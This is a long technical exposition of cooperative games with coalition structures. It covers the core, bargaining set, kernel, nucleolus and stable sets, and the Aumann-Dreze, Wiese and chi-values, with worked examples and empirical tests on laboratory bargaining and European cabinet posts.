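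Suppose players 1 and 2 in the worked example have formed a pair and divided the 6 as (5, 1, 0). Player 1 gets too much, but the pair cannot fix this by a blocking move, since any new division of the 6 would hurt one of them. Players 2 and 3, however, can form a pair worth 2 and take 1.5 and 0.5, which leaves player 1 with nothing and lowers the total from 6 to 2. Players 1 and 2 can then reunite and divide the 6 again as (3.5, 2.5, 0), which is in the core.

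The general proof works similarly, with a fixed core outcome as the target. A player is overpaid if he or she currently gets more than in the target. When the players' total is below the maximum, some component of the target partition can gain by forming. Once all the target components have their full worths, any coalition that still blocks leaves behind at least one overpaid player, who then gets only what he or she can earn alone. If the gains are divided suitably, nobody becomes newly overpaid, so the process must end.

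Béal, Rémila and Solal (2011), in *On the number of blocks required to access the coalition structure core*, show that (n² + 4n)/4 moves are always enough. This gives at most 5 moves for three players and 35 for ten. To derive the bound, suppose the target has p components. Rebuilding them takes at most p moves. Each overpaid player may then require one more blocking move and another round of rebuilding. There are at most n − p such players, because no component of the target can consist entirely of overpaid players at that stage. The total is therefore at most p + (n − p)(p + 1), which is largest when p is about half of n.

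These results prove that a short path exists, but players who block whenever they can may not follow it. Kóczy and Lauwers give an example with three players in which each pair is worth 2 and all three together are worth 6. From (1, 1, 0), player 3 can join player 1, giving (1, 0, 1). Player 2 can then join player 3, giving (0, 1, 1), and player 1 can join player 2 to return to (1, 1, 0). The players could repeat this cycle forever, even though at any point all three could agree on 2 each. The accessibility theorem therefore supports the core as a possible end of bargaining, but to predict the outcome we would also need to know which blocking moves players choose.

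### Finding the best partition among many players

Finding an efficient structure is computationally hard in general, but computer scientists have developed several ways to reduce the work. Rahwan and colleagues sort partitions into classes by the sizes of their components and calculate the most that a partition in each class could earn. In the worked example, a pair and a single player can earn at most 6 + 0. Once the search finds a partition worth 6, it can discard the class that keeps all three players together, which earns 5, and the class that separates them all, which earns 0. With 27 players, their algorithm found the best partition in 0.175 percent of the time that an improved version of dynamic programming took.

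Dynamic programming can also skip some of the cuts. With four players, for example, it can ignore the cuts of three-player coalitions, because cutting N and then cutting pairs is enough to reach every partition. In *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2024) choose in advance which coalition sizes to cut. For ten players, they run two searches in parallel, one cutting coalitions of sizes 2, 4, 6 and 10 and the other cutting sizes 2, 8 and 10, which together cover all the partitions. Combined with two other search techniques, this method was faster than the best earlier exact algorithms on all the types of worths they tested.

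Exact methods still work only up to about 30 to 40 players. For larger games, *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) presents SALDAE, which moves between partitions by splitting and merging components. It can handle thousands of players but does not guarantee the best partition within a limited time. In a comparison with exact solutions in games of up to 20 players, SALDAE found the best partition in 91 percent of cases when worths were drawn from an exponential distribution, while two competing methods found it in 7 and 5 percent. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) covers greedy and convex approximations, and *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) covers games with uncertain worths.

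By Theorem 10, a partition that earns even slightly less than the maximum has an empty core, though the incentive to leave it may be small. If the partition earns d less than an efficient structure with q components, then under any division at least one of those components could gain d/q or more by forming. Without a bound on d, a user cannot tell whether this gain is negligible.

Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, search for partitions and stable payoffs at the same time. In their test games, players pool budgets to buy from a list of 50 items, so finding even one coalition's worth requires solving an optimisation problem. Their method computes worths only as needed. It proposes a partition and a division, looks for a coalition that would block them, adds the corresponding inequality and solves again. They certified the best stable partition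 in games with up to 16 players. In a game with 30 players, the method came within 1 percent of an upper bound on the best total after computing 766 of the roughly one billion worths.

Stability is a weaker condition in these results than membership in the core, because Lee and colleagues let a coalition block only if all its members belong to the same component. In the 0-8-9 game, for example, (4, 4, 0) with the structure {1, 2}, {3} is stable in their sense, since neither player 1 nor player 2 would do better alone. It is not in the core, because either of them could do better with player 3. A stable outcome in this weaker sense always exists, since it is stable for every player to stay alone, but the players may earn less in total than they would under the best partition.

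In most of the games that Lee and colleagues solved exactly, the best partition that was stable in this sense earned as much as the best partition overall. The exception was a game with eight players, in which the best partition earned 5,609 and the best stable one earned 5,606. Any division in the full core would add up to 5,609 and would also be stable in this weaker sense. No division meets both conditions, so the core of that game is empty for every partition.

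## Weighing complaints within a component

The core is empty in Maschler's 0-8-9 game and in the case of the professors who stay in their own countries, so choosing a division in these games requires a milder test. The bargaining set, the kernel and the nucleolus are based on the complaints that players have about their shares. In the bargaining set and the kernel, players can complain only against members of their own component, but they can look for partners in any component.

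### Objections and counter-objections

Suppose players i and j belong to the same component, and x is the proposed division. An objection of i against j is a coalition S that includes i but not j, together with a way to divide v(S) that gives i more than x does and gives nobody else in S less. To counter it, j needs a coalition T that includes j but not i. T must be able to give all its members at least what they get in x, and give any members it shares with S at least what i offered them. The bargaining set for a partition B contains the divisions in X_B at which every objection has a counter-objection.

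Airiau stresses in *Cooperative Games Lecture 4* that player i objects in order to make j hand over part of j's share, not to change the partition.

In the business-lunch example, v(12) = v(13) = 1 and v(23) = 1/2. Player 2 could defend her share of 1/3 against player 1's threat to keep 5/6, but not if player 1 asks for less. If player 1 keeps 0.7 and offers player 3 the other 0.3, player 2 would need about 0.63 to match the offer and keep her 1/3, but she and player 3 are worth only 0.5 together.

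If player 2's share is s, player 1 can offer player 3 almost s. Player 2 can match this offer and keep s only if 2s is at most 1/2, so s can be at most 1/4. If s is below 1/4, player 2 can offer player 3 almost 1/2 − s, and player 1 would need more than 1 to match that and keep 1 − s. The bargaining set for the partition {1, 2}, {3} therefore contains only (3/4, 1/4, 0).

In the 0-8-9 game, the bargaining set also gives a single answer for each partition:

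- **Players 1 and 2 form a pair.** At (4, 4, 0), player 1 can offer player 3 almost 4, but player 2 can make the same offer and still keep 4. At (5, 3, 0), player 2 could take 3.5 and offer player 3 the other 4.5. Player 1 would need 9.5 to match this, and he and player 3 are worth only 8. Only (4, 4, 0) survives.
- **All three form one component.** At (3, 3, 3), player 1 can offer player 3 almost 5, and player 2 can match that and keep 3. At (4, 3, 2), player 3 could keep 2.5 and offer player 2 the other 5.5. Player 1 would again need 9.5. Only (3, 3, 3) survives.

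These are the divisions that Aumann and Dreze expected at the lunch with two guests and the lunch with three.

Airiau states the general result that the bargaining set is non-empty whenever X_B is non-empty. The bargaining set also contains the core, since no player has an objection to a division in the core.

However, the test can be too lenient. In one of Airiau's examples, five players have one vote each, a sixth has none, and any coalition with three votes earns 1. The bargaining set for the all-player coalition includes the division that gives each voter 1/7 and the player without a vote 2/7. If player 1 objects by forming a coalition with players 2 and 3, he must keep more than 1/7, so one of his partners gets less than 3/7. The player without a vote can then form a coalition with that partner and players 4 and 5, give the partner 3/7 and the other two 1/7 each, and still keep 2/7.

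### The kernel and the nucleolus

The kernel and the nucleolus measure how strong each complaint is. The excess of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the total its members could gain by acting without the other players.

Player i's complaint against another member j of the same component is the largest excess of any coalition that includes i but not j. In the kernel, the two players' complaints against each other must be equal, unless the player with the weaker complaint already receives only what he or she could earn alone.

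This excludes Airiau's odd division. Player 1's best coalition without the player who has no vote has three voters and an excess of 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. The best coalition for the player without a vote adds three voters other than player 1 and has an excess of 1 − 5/7 = 2/7. Player 1 therefore has the stronger complaint, and the player without a vote has 2/7 to give up.

The nucleolus considers all the coalitions together:

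1. Find the divisions in X_B that make the largest excess as small as possible.
2. If several remain, set aside the coalitions whose excess cannot change any more, and make the largest remaining excess as small as possible.
3. Repeat until one division is left.

Each step is a linear program, and the result is always a single division if X_B is non-empty. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, illustrate the idea with three players who share 42 as one component. The pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have worths of 20, 30 and 40, and single players have 0. With an equal split of 14 each, {2, 3} has the largest excess, 40 − 28 = 12. Moving 10 from player 1 to player 2 leaves the largest excess at 12, now for {1, 3}. Moving the 10 to player 3 instead gives the nucleolus, (4, 14, 24), where each pair has an excess of 2. The three excesses always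 add up to 90 − 84 = 6, so lowering one below 2 would raise another above 2.

The nucleolus always lies in the kernel, which lies in the bargaining set. When the core is non-empty, it also contains the nucleolus. In the earlier game with v(12) = 6, v(13) = 3, v(23) = 2 and v(123) = 5, the core for {1, 2}, {3} runs from (3, 3, 0) to (4, 2, 0), and the bargaining set is the same segment. Player 1's strongest complaint comes from {1, 3} and equals 3 − x_1. Player 2's comes from {2, 3} and equals 2 − x_2, which is x_1 − 4. The two complaints are equal at x_1 = 3.5, so the kernel and the nucleolus both give (3.5, 2.5, 0), the midpoint of the core.

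### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable sets instead compare payoff vectors by dominance. One vector dominates another if every member of some coalition gets more in the first than in the second, and the coalition can secure those payoffs on its own. In a stable set, no vector dominates another, and every vector outside the set is dominated by at least one vector in it.

In *Lectures on Game Theory*, Aumann analyzes a three-player game in which any pair, or all three together, can earn 1. One stable set for the all-player coalition contains the three equal splits (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). In other stable sets, one player gets a fixed amount below 1/2 and the remaining two may divide the rest in any way.

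Aumann and Dreze adapt the definition to a partition by requiring all the vectors to lie in X_B. This can remove the effect of outside options. In the 0-8-9 game with {1, 2}, {3}, player 3 gets 0 in every vector in X_B, so he cannot gain by moving from one to another. Players 1 and 2 cannot both gain, since they always share 8. No vector dominates another, so the only stable set is the entire segment from (8, 0, 0) to (0, 8, 0).

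### Why a component cannot be solved alone

Treating each component as a separate game and ignoring the players outside it can give the wrong answer, as Aumann and Dreze show with a four-player voting game. Players 1, 2 and 3 have one vote each and player 4 has two. A coalition with at least three votes earns 1, and any other earns 0. Player 1 is alone, and players 2, 3 and 4 have formed a component with 1 to divide.

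Within the component, player 4 can win with either player 2 or player 3, but those two cannot win without her. If either of them gets anything, player 4 and the other one can complain that it is too much. The nucleolus of the component taken alone is therefore (0, 0, 1), which gives player 4 everything.

In the full game, players 2 and 3 can also win with player 1, and so can player 4. Player 1 currently gets 0. The largest excesses are those of two coalitions:

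- {1, 4} has an excess of 1 − x_4.
- {1, 2, 3} has an excess of 1 − x_2 − x_3, which equals x_4.

The larger of the two is smallest when x_4 = 1/2. The next complaints are those of {2, 4}, whose excess is x_3, and {3, 4}, whose excess is x_2. Since x_2 and x_3 add up to 1/2, the larger of them is smallest when both are 1/4. The nucleolus is (0, 1/4, 1/4, 1/2).

Players 1, 2 and 3 have the same voting power, but player 1 gets 0 while players 2 and 3 each get 1/4. The kernel and the nucleolus guarantee substitutes equal payoffs only when they are in the same component, whereas the core does so only when they are in different components.

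### Hiring outsiders at their current pay

A component can still be solved separately if its game takes account of outside opportunities. Aumann and Dreze do this with an auxiliary game, v*_x, which Maschler and Bezalel Peleg had introduced in 1967 for the kernel. For a component Bk and a division x, it works as follows:

1. Hold the payoffs of everyone outside Bk at their level in x.
2. Let each subgroup S smaller than Bk hire any group T of outsiders, or nobody. It must pay the people it hires what they get now, and it keeps the rest of what S and T earn together.
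3. Set v*_x(S) equal to the most that S can keep.
4. Leave the worth of Bk itself at v(Bk).

In symbols, for every non-empty S smaller than Bk,

v*_x(S) = max { v(S ∪ T) − x(T) : T is a set of players outside Bk }.

In the voting game, the only outsider is player 1, who costs nothing to hire.

| Subgroup | Worth on its own | Whom it hires | Worth in v*_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | 0 | nobody | 0 |
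| {3} | 0 | nobody | 0 |
| {4} | 0 | player 1 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | player 1 | 1 |
| {2, 4} | 1 | nobody | 1 |
| {3, 4} | 1 | nobody | 1 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 1 | not allowed | 1 |

The worths of {4} and {2, 3} have risen from 0 to 1. Their excesses are 1 − x_4 and x_4, the same as those of {1, 4} and {1, 2, 3} in the full game. The excesses of {2, 4} and {3, 4} are again x_3 and x_2. The nucleolus of the auxiliary game is therefore (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), which is what players 2, 3 and 4 get in the full game.

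Aumann and Dreze's Theorems 4 to 8 relate the full game to the auxiliary game for five solutions. They assume that each player alone has worth 0 and that the members of Bk divide v(Bk) with no negative payoffs. In each theorem, x belongs to the solution for the partition B, and the payoffs outside Bk stay fixed.

| Theorem | Solution | Ways for Bk to divide its worth while staying in the solution |
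|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nucleolus | Exactly the nucleolus of the auxiliary game |
| 5 | Core | Exactly the core of the auxiliary game |
| 6 | Stable set | A stable set of the auxiliary game |
| 7 | Bargaining set | Contained in the bargaining set of the auxiliary game, which may be larger |
| 8 | Kernel | Exactly the kernel of the auxiliary game, with 0 as each player's floor |

The same function, v*_x, works for several solutions because they all start from what coalitions could gain relative to x. The outsiders' payoffs stay fixed while the members of Bk negotiate their shares, so a subgroup S makes its strongest case by choosing the outsiders who add the most beyond their current payoffs. Its excess is v*_x(S) − x(S). The core requires every such excess to be at most 0, the kernel balances the largest excesses for each pair of players, and the nucleolus minimizes the largest excess, then the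 next largest, and so on.

Iñarra and colleagues describe the same construction for an arbitrary group of players and call it the Davis-Maschler reduced game. The core, the nucleolus, the kernel and the bargaining set are consistent with it, meaning that if the other players leave with their payoffs, the remaining players have no reason to revise theirs. The Shapley value lacks this property and is also the only solution in Aumann and Dreze's paper that does not use v*_x.

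### Where the auxiliary game falls short

The bargaining set satisfies only the weaker inclusion because objections can include promises to outsiders. In the voting game, players 2 and 3 must get equal shares, and their common share t lies between 1/5 and 1/4. Both limits come from promises to player 1:

- **Above 1/4.** At (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4), player 4 can take 0.5 and promise player 1 the other 0.5. Players 2 and 3 would then need 1.1 to match the promise and keep their shares.
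- **Below 1/5.** At (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8), player 2 can take 0.2 and promise players 1 and 3 0.4 each. Player 4 needs one of them to win, and would have to find 1.2.

In the auxiliary game, player 1 still requires no payoff after these promises, so both objections are easy to answer. The bargaining set of the auxiliary game therefore allows any t from 0 to 1/3. The value t = 0.3 passes every test in this game, so the upper limit of 1/4 that Aumann and Dreze give for t is too low. The correction does not affect their conclusion that the auxiliary game can admit too many divisions.

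The problem with Theorem 6 is more serious, because the theorem is false as printed. In the 0-8-9 game with the partition {1, 2}, {3}, the stable set is the entire segment of divisions between players 1 and 2. In the auxiliary game, player 1 alone has worth 8, because he can join with player 3, whose payoff is 0, and keep all 8. The division (5, 3) dominates (4, 4) through player 1 alone, so the segment is not stable. The full and auxiliary games differ because domination requires every member of a coalition to gain, and outsiders who join at their current payoff gain nothing. If domination required only that the outsiders lose nothing, they would agree in this example.

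v*_x can also be hard to compute in practice because it depends on the payoffs outside the component. These are known in advance when every other player is alone, as in the voting game. If there are two large components, each one's auxiliary game depends on how the other divides its worth, so the modeller has to solve for both together.

Players in a component can ignore outsiders if the game is decomposable, meaning that every coalition earns exactly the sum of what its members from each component could earn as a separate group. The core, the kernel and the nucleolus can then be found one component at a time.

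### The salary rule

Aumann and Dreze apply the auxiliary game to the professors who prefer to stay in their own country. A professor's worth alone in v*_x is the salary he or she could earn abroad, w_i. Suppose these salaries do not depend on how many colleagues also leave, so that a subgroup's worth is the sum of its members' foreign salaries. The country's budget, v(Bk), is less than the total of all the foreign salaries by D.

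Let d_i be the difference between professor i's foreign salary and the salary at home. These deductions must add up to D. The excess of a subgroup is the sum of its members' deductions, so the group of everyone except professor i has an excess of D − d_i. The largest of these belongs to the group that leaves out the professor with the smallest deduction. Reducing it means raising the smallest deduction, and this can continue until all the deductions are equal. With n professors, the nucleolus is

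x_i = w_i − D/n.

For example, if two professors could earn 100 and 80 abroad and the budget is 150, the shortfall is 30. Each gives up 15, leaving them with 85 and 65. A proportional cut would give them about 83.3 and 66.7, so the flat deduction favours the professor with the better foreign offer.

The formula applies only if nobody's foreign salary is smaller than the deduction. With foreign salaries of 100 and 10 and a budget of 50, equal deductions of 30 would leave the second professor with −20. The nucleolus does not let any payoff fall below zero, so it gives (50, 0). The assumption that foreign salaries are independent also matters in larger groups. If three specialists could all apply for the same post abroad, each could cite its salary, but two of them together could count it only once.

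### Tests in the laboratory

Symmetric games provide little evidence for these solutions, because pairs of experimental subjects who split their points equally may be balancing threats or simply following a norm of equality. A useful test needs players with different opportunities.

Suppose that in the voting game player 4, who has two votes, forms a pair with player 2, who has one. The kernel gives them 1/2 each, because at that split the best coalition each could form without the other has the same excess. The bargaining set allows player 4 any share from 1/2 to 2/3. If she took more than 2/3, player 2 could promise players 1 and 3 more than player 4 could offer either of them while keeping her own share. Dividing the payoff in proportion to votes would give player 4 2/3.

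In *Test of the Kernel and Two Bargaining Set Models*, Horowitz and Rapoport compared the bargaining set with two of its subsets, the kernel and the competitive bargaining set. Twelve groups played four- and five-person games under computer control. Rapoport and Kahan also used computer-controlled bargaining, in which players exchanged messages from a small vocabulary, and reported support for the bargaining set in 1976.

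In another experiment, 180 subjects bargained in groups of three. A version of the bargaining set that uses the Shapley value as a standard of fairness predicted their payoffs better than the kernel or an equal-share rule. Relatively few outcomes were in the core, even though it was non-empty. These results count against the core as a description of behaviour, but they do not clearly favour threats over fairness, because this version of the bargaining set includes both.

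### Tests on cabinet posts

Coalition governments provide a test outside the laboratory, because the governing parties must divide a fixed number of cabinet posts. In the main rival theory, the sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that each party's share of the rewards would be proportional to the resources it contributed, which here are its seats in parliament.

In *Bargaining Theory and Portfolio Payoffs in European Coalition Governments 1945-1983*, Schofield and Laver (1983) compared the three predictions for 134 governments in twelve countries, with 406 party shares. They used a stricter version of the bargaining set, in which an objection may target several partners at once and those partners must answer it together. This version can be empty, in which case they used an approximation. Where it allowed a range of divisions, they generally took a central one.

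Gamson's rule accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the number of posts, the bargaining set for 77 percent and the kernel for 53 percent. The kernel added nothing when combined with the other two predictions. All three tended to predict too many posts for large parties and too few for small ones.

The results behind the average differ greatly between countries. In Germany, Gamson's rule accounted for 96 percent of the variation and the bargaining set for 39 percent. In Belgium, the figures were 78 and 94 percent, and in Finland 83 and 95 percent. The bargaining set also did better in Denmark, Iceland and Sweden, while Gamson's rule did better in Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway. The results for Italy and the Netherlands were mixed.

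Schofield and Laver note that Gamson's rule tended to fit better where there were few parties. They suggest that any two of three parties can often form a majority, so bargaining would be unstable and the parties fall back on a norm of proportionality. Alternatively, parties in these countries may bargain mainly over policy and divide posts, which matter less to them, according to seats. The data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

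The Belgian government of November 1958 shows how the predictions can differ. The Christian Social Party and the Liberals had 19 posts to divide. A majority required 107 of the 212 seats.

| | Christian Social Party | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 104 | 21 |
| Posts received | 13 | 6 |
| Gamson's rule | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| Kernel | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Bargaining set, as Schofield and Laver apply it | 13 | 6 |

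The Liberals could form a majority of exactly 107 with the 84 Socialists and 2 Communists. If they had only five posts, they could take six in the new coalition and offer the Socialists seven and the Communists six. The Christian Social Party could answer only by winning over at least one of those parties, but it could offer just five posts while keeping its 14, fewer than either party would get from the Liberals. If the Liberals had six posts, the Christian Social Party could answer this kind of objection. If the Liberals took seven, 12 would remain for the other two parties, so at least one would get six or fewer. The Christian Social Party could match that and keep 13.

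The table's exact fit at 13 to 6 is weaker evidence than it looks, because splits of 12 to 7, 11 to 8 and 10 to 9 also pass the test of objections and counter-objections. The bargaining set predicts only that the Liberals get at least six posts, which rules out Gamson's prediction of about three.

The prediction also depends on which coalitions are possible. Schofield and Laver placed no restrictions on them, although they acknowledge that ideology could make some impossible. The Socialists, Liberals and single Flemish deputy together had 106 seats, one short of a majority. If no party would govern with the Communists, every majority needed the Christian Social Party, and the bargaining set would give it all 19 posts. Testing the bargaining set on real governments therefore also tests the modeller's judgement about which threats the parties could carry out.

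## Dividing a component's worth by a value formula

A value formula always gives exactly one division of a component's worth. It calculates each player's payoff from what that player adds to different coalitions. Tests based on blocking and complaints can allow a wide range of divisions, and the core can allow none.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known formula in 1953. If the players join a group one at a time, each receives the amount by which he or she raises the group's worth. A player's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders of joining.

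For the three municipalities, v(12) = v(13) = 10, v(23) = 0 and v(123) = 20, so the six orders give these contributions:

| Order of arrival | Municipality 1 | Municipality 2 | Municipality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With n players, the general formula is

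Sh_i = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

The same payoffs also follow from a bargaining argument, which Wiese sums up in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* as "where would you be without me". Under the Shapley value, any two players would each lose the same amount if the other withdrew. If municipality 2 withdrew, municipalities 1 and 3 would share their 10 equally, so municipality 1 would lose 5. If municipality 1 withdrew, municipality 2 would save nothing, so it would also lose 5.

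### Four axioms for a partition

Aumann and Dreze extend the value to a partition B through four axioms:

1. Relative efficiency: the members of each component share exactly its worth.
2. Symmetry: if players swap roles within their components, their payoffs swap too. Substitutes in the same component therefore get equal payoffs.
3. Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's payoff is the sum of his or her payoffs in those two.
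4. Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Aumann and Dreze prove that exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions. The rule, now called the Aumann-Dreze value, treats each component as a separate game and gives each player their Shapley value in that game.

The proof uses unanimity games. In the unanimity game u_T, a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise.

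1. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, in exactly one way. A game with n players consists of 2^n − 1 worths, and there are equally many unanimity games, none of which is a combination of the others.
2. By additivity, it is therefore enough to find the payoffs in a single weighted game c·u_T.
3. Players outside T are null players and get 0.
4. If T lies inside one component, that component earns c. Symmetry then gives each member of T an equal share, c/|T|.
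5. If T is spread over several components, none of them contains all of T, so each earns 0. Members of T in the same component must get equal amounts that add up to 0, so each gets 0.

There is therefore at most one such rule, and the Shapley value of each component satisfies all four axioms.

The municipalities' game is the sum 10·u_12 + 10·u_13. With the partition {1, 2}, {3}, the first term gives municipalities 1 and 2 a payoff of 5 each. The second term gives nothing, because municipalities 1 and 3 are in different components. The Aumann-Dreze value is therefore (5, 5, 0). Municipality 1 could also save 10 with municipality 3, while municipality 2 could save nothing with municipality 3, but step 5 removes this difference between municipalities 1 and 2.

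Under every component-efficient rule, payoffs add up to less than v(N) when the partition earns less than v(N). The Aumann-Dreze value is one such rule, and *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles* classes it as inefficient because its payoffs may not add up to v(N).

### The gloves game

Suppose players L1 and L2 each own a left glove, and players R1 to R4 each own a right glove. A coalition's worth is the number of matching pairs it can make. L1 has teamed up with R1, and L2 with R2, while R3 and R4 are alone. How should L1 and R1 divide their coalition's worth of 1?

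| Rule | Left-glove owner | Right-glove owner |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Dreze value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wiese value | 43/60 (about 0.72) | 17/60 (about 0.28) |
| Chi-value | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Core | 1 | 0 |

The Aumann-Dreze value gives an equal split because, within the pair, each glove is useless without the other. In the core, L1 gets everything, because L1 and R3 could block any smaller share. Casajus and Kohl (2013), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, criticize the equal split for not reflecting the scarcity of left gloves, and the core for not reflecting that R1's glove is half of a working pair.

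Harald Wiese proposed an intermediate rule in 2007. The players again arrive in random order and receive their contributions, except that the last member of each component to arrive gets whatever remains of the component's worth.

L1 contributes 1 in two cases. The first, with probability 1/4, is that L1 arrives before R1 and finds a spare right glove. The second is that L1 arrives after R1, which has probability 1/2, and R1 has not already paired with L2. R1 has already paired with L2 only if L2 arrives first and R1 second, which has probability 1/30. L1's average payoff is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/30 = 43/60.

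### Deriving the chi-value

Casajus (2009), in *Outside options, component efficiency, and stability*, based another rule on the splitting axiom. Under this axiom, when a component splits, players who stay together should all gain or lose the same amount.

The formula for the chi-value follows in three steps:

1. If all the players form a single component, the rule is the Shapley value. Casajus keeps Aumann and Dreze's axioms for this case.
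2. Any other partition splits up that single component. By the splitting axiom, all the members of a component B must therefore differ from their Shapley values by the same amount, d.
3. The payoffs in B must add up to v(B). Hence d is v(B) minus the members' total Shapley value, divided by the number of members.

In symbols, for a player i in component B,

χ_i = Sh_i + [ v(B) − Sh(B) ] / |B|,

where Sh(B) is the total Shapley value of the members of B in the full game. Casajus and Kohl cheerfully describe it as the Shapley value made component efficient "by a brute force attack".

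To apply the formula to the gloves game, we first need the Shapley values of all six players. A right-glove owner adds 1 only if left gloves outnumber right gloves on arrival. This can happen in three ways:

- The player arrives second, after one left glove. The probability is 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.
- The player arrives third, after both left gloves. The probability is 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60.
- The player arrives fourth, after both left gloves and one right glove. The probability is 1/6 × 3/10 = 1/20.

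These add up to 2/15. The four right-glove owners together get 8/15. The total worth is 2, so each of the two left-glove owners gets 11/15. The Shapley values of L1 and R1 add up to 13/15, but their pair is worth 1. Each gets half of the remaining 2/15, so L1 gets 11/15 + 1/15 = 4/5 and R1 gets 2/15 + 1/15 = 1/5. R3 and R4 each have a Shapley value of 2/15 but earn nothing alone, so the correction brings them down to 0.

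The splitting axiom makes the correction equal. If L1 and R1 instead scaled up their Shapley values in proportion, they would get 11/13 and 2/13. The gap between them would grow from 9/15 to 9/13, so the split would favour L1.

### Giving up the null-player axiom

A component-efficient rule that takes outside options into account may have to break the null-player axiom. Casajus and Kohl show why with a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 earn 1 together and player 3 adds nothing to any coalition. Under the partition {1}, {2, 3}, players 2 and 3 have 0 to divide. If player 3 gets 0 as a null player, player 2 must also get 0, even though she, unlike player 3, could earn something with player 1. Giving player 2 a positive payoff for this opportunity would require giving player 3 a negative one, which violates the axiom.

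The chi-value gives player 2 a payoff of 1/4 and player 3 −1/4, while the Wiese value gives them 1/6 and −1/6. Both rules satisfy only a weaker version of the axiom, in which a null player gets nothing when all the players form one component.

Casajus and Kohl reply that player 3's loss is harmless because players would not form this partition. The reply works if players choose their partners according to the chi-value, since Casajus proved that every game has a stable partition under that value. It is weaker if the partition exists for reasons outside v, as with Aumann and Dreze's professors. Player 3 would then get a negative payoff in his group when he could get 0 alone. Anyone who applies the chi-value to a given partition should therefore check that each player gets at least v(i).

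The Wiese and chi-values share component efficiency, symmetry within components and additivity. To single out his value, Wiese adds an axiom that fixes what the null players in a component C pay in the unanimity game u_T. If T is spread over several components, their combined payoff is

−( |C ∩ T| / |T| ) × ( |C \ T| / |C ∪ T| ).

In the example, C = {2, 3} and T = {1, 2}, so player 3 gets −(1/2) × (1/3) = −1/6. Casajus and Kohl call this axiom technical and non-intuitive. They have a rival rule to defend, but their criticism seems fair because the axiom restates the formula's result, and it is difficult to see why anyone would accept it without already accepting the formula. The splitting axiom has a meaning that players could discuss, though they might still reject it. For example, when a firm breaks up, a partner who relied heavily on the departing colleagues may well expect to lose more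 than one who did not.

*Null players, outside options, and stability* (Casajus and La Mura, 2023) proposes a component-efficient rule that respects outside options and still gives null players nothing. It applies to monotonic games, in which adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. The uniqueness proof for the Aumann-Dreze value also works for monotonic games, so the rule must violate either additivity or symmetry within components. It also cannot reward player 2 in the example above, because she and player 3 still have 0 to divide.

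### Should outside options count?

The best argument for ignoring outside options is that many of them are too weak to matter. Suppose players 1 and 2 earn 10 together, players 1 and 3 earn 3, players 2 and 3 earn nothing, and all three earn 10. Players 1 and 2 have formed a pair, and player 1 threatens to leave unless he gets more than 5, although he could get at most 3 elsewhere. In many models of alternating offers, this threat has no effect. The partners split equally unless one of them has an outside option worth more than an equal share, a result known as the outside option principle. The Aumann-Dreze value also gives each partner 5, but the chi-value gives 5.75 to player 1 and 4.25 to player 2.

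The Aumann-Dreze value also requires much less information than the chi-value. For a pair in a game with 30 players, it uses only three worths, those of each player alone and that of the pair. The chi-value starts from the Shapley value of the full game, which depends on more than a billion worths, most of them for coalitions that nobody has ever tried to form.

The gloves game supports the opposite view. L1 doesn't need to bluff, because R3 has a suitable glove and currently earns nothing. Casajus and Kohl quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who wrote in 1944 that alliances that did not form still have a "virtual" existence and influence how the actual partners divide their proceeds. Maschler later described a similar stage of bargaining, in which the players have settled on their coalitions and stopped listening to outsiders but may still base their shares on outside opportunities. Aumann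 and Dreze's own business lunches fit this description, but the Aumann-Dreze value ignores outside opportunities.

A simpler market shows how much weight each rule gives to scarcity. Suppose one player has a left glove, m players each have a right glove, and the left-glove owner has paired with one of them. The left-glove owner gets 1/2 under the Aumann-Dreze value, m/(m + 1) under the Wiese value and 1 − 1/(2m) under the chi-value.

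| Right gloves | Aumann-Dreze | Wiese | Chi | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1 |

The core payoff to a left glove's owner jumps to 1 as soon as there is one spare right glove, and adding more right gloves doesn't change it. The Wiese and chi-values rise gradually as right gloves are added. Wiese works out the case of two plentiful gloves and one scarce one. His equations give the scarce glove's owner 3/4, as in the table, but the printed result swaps the two shares.

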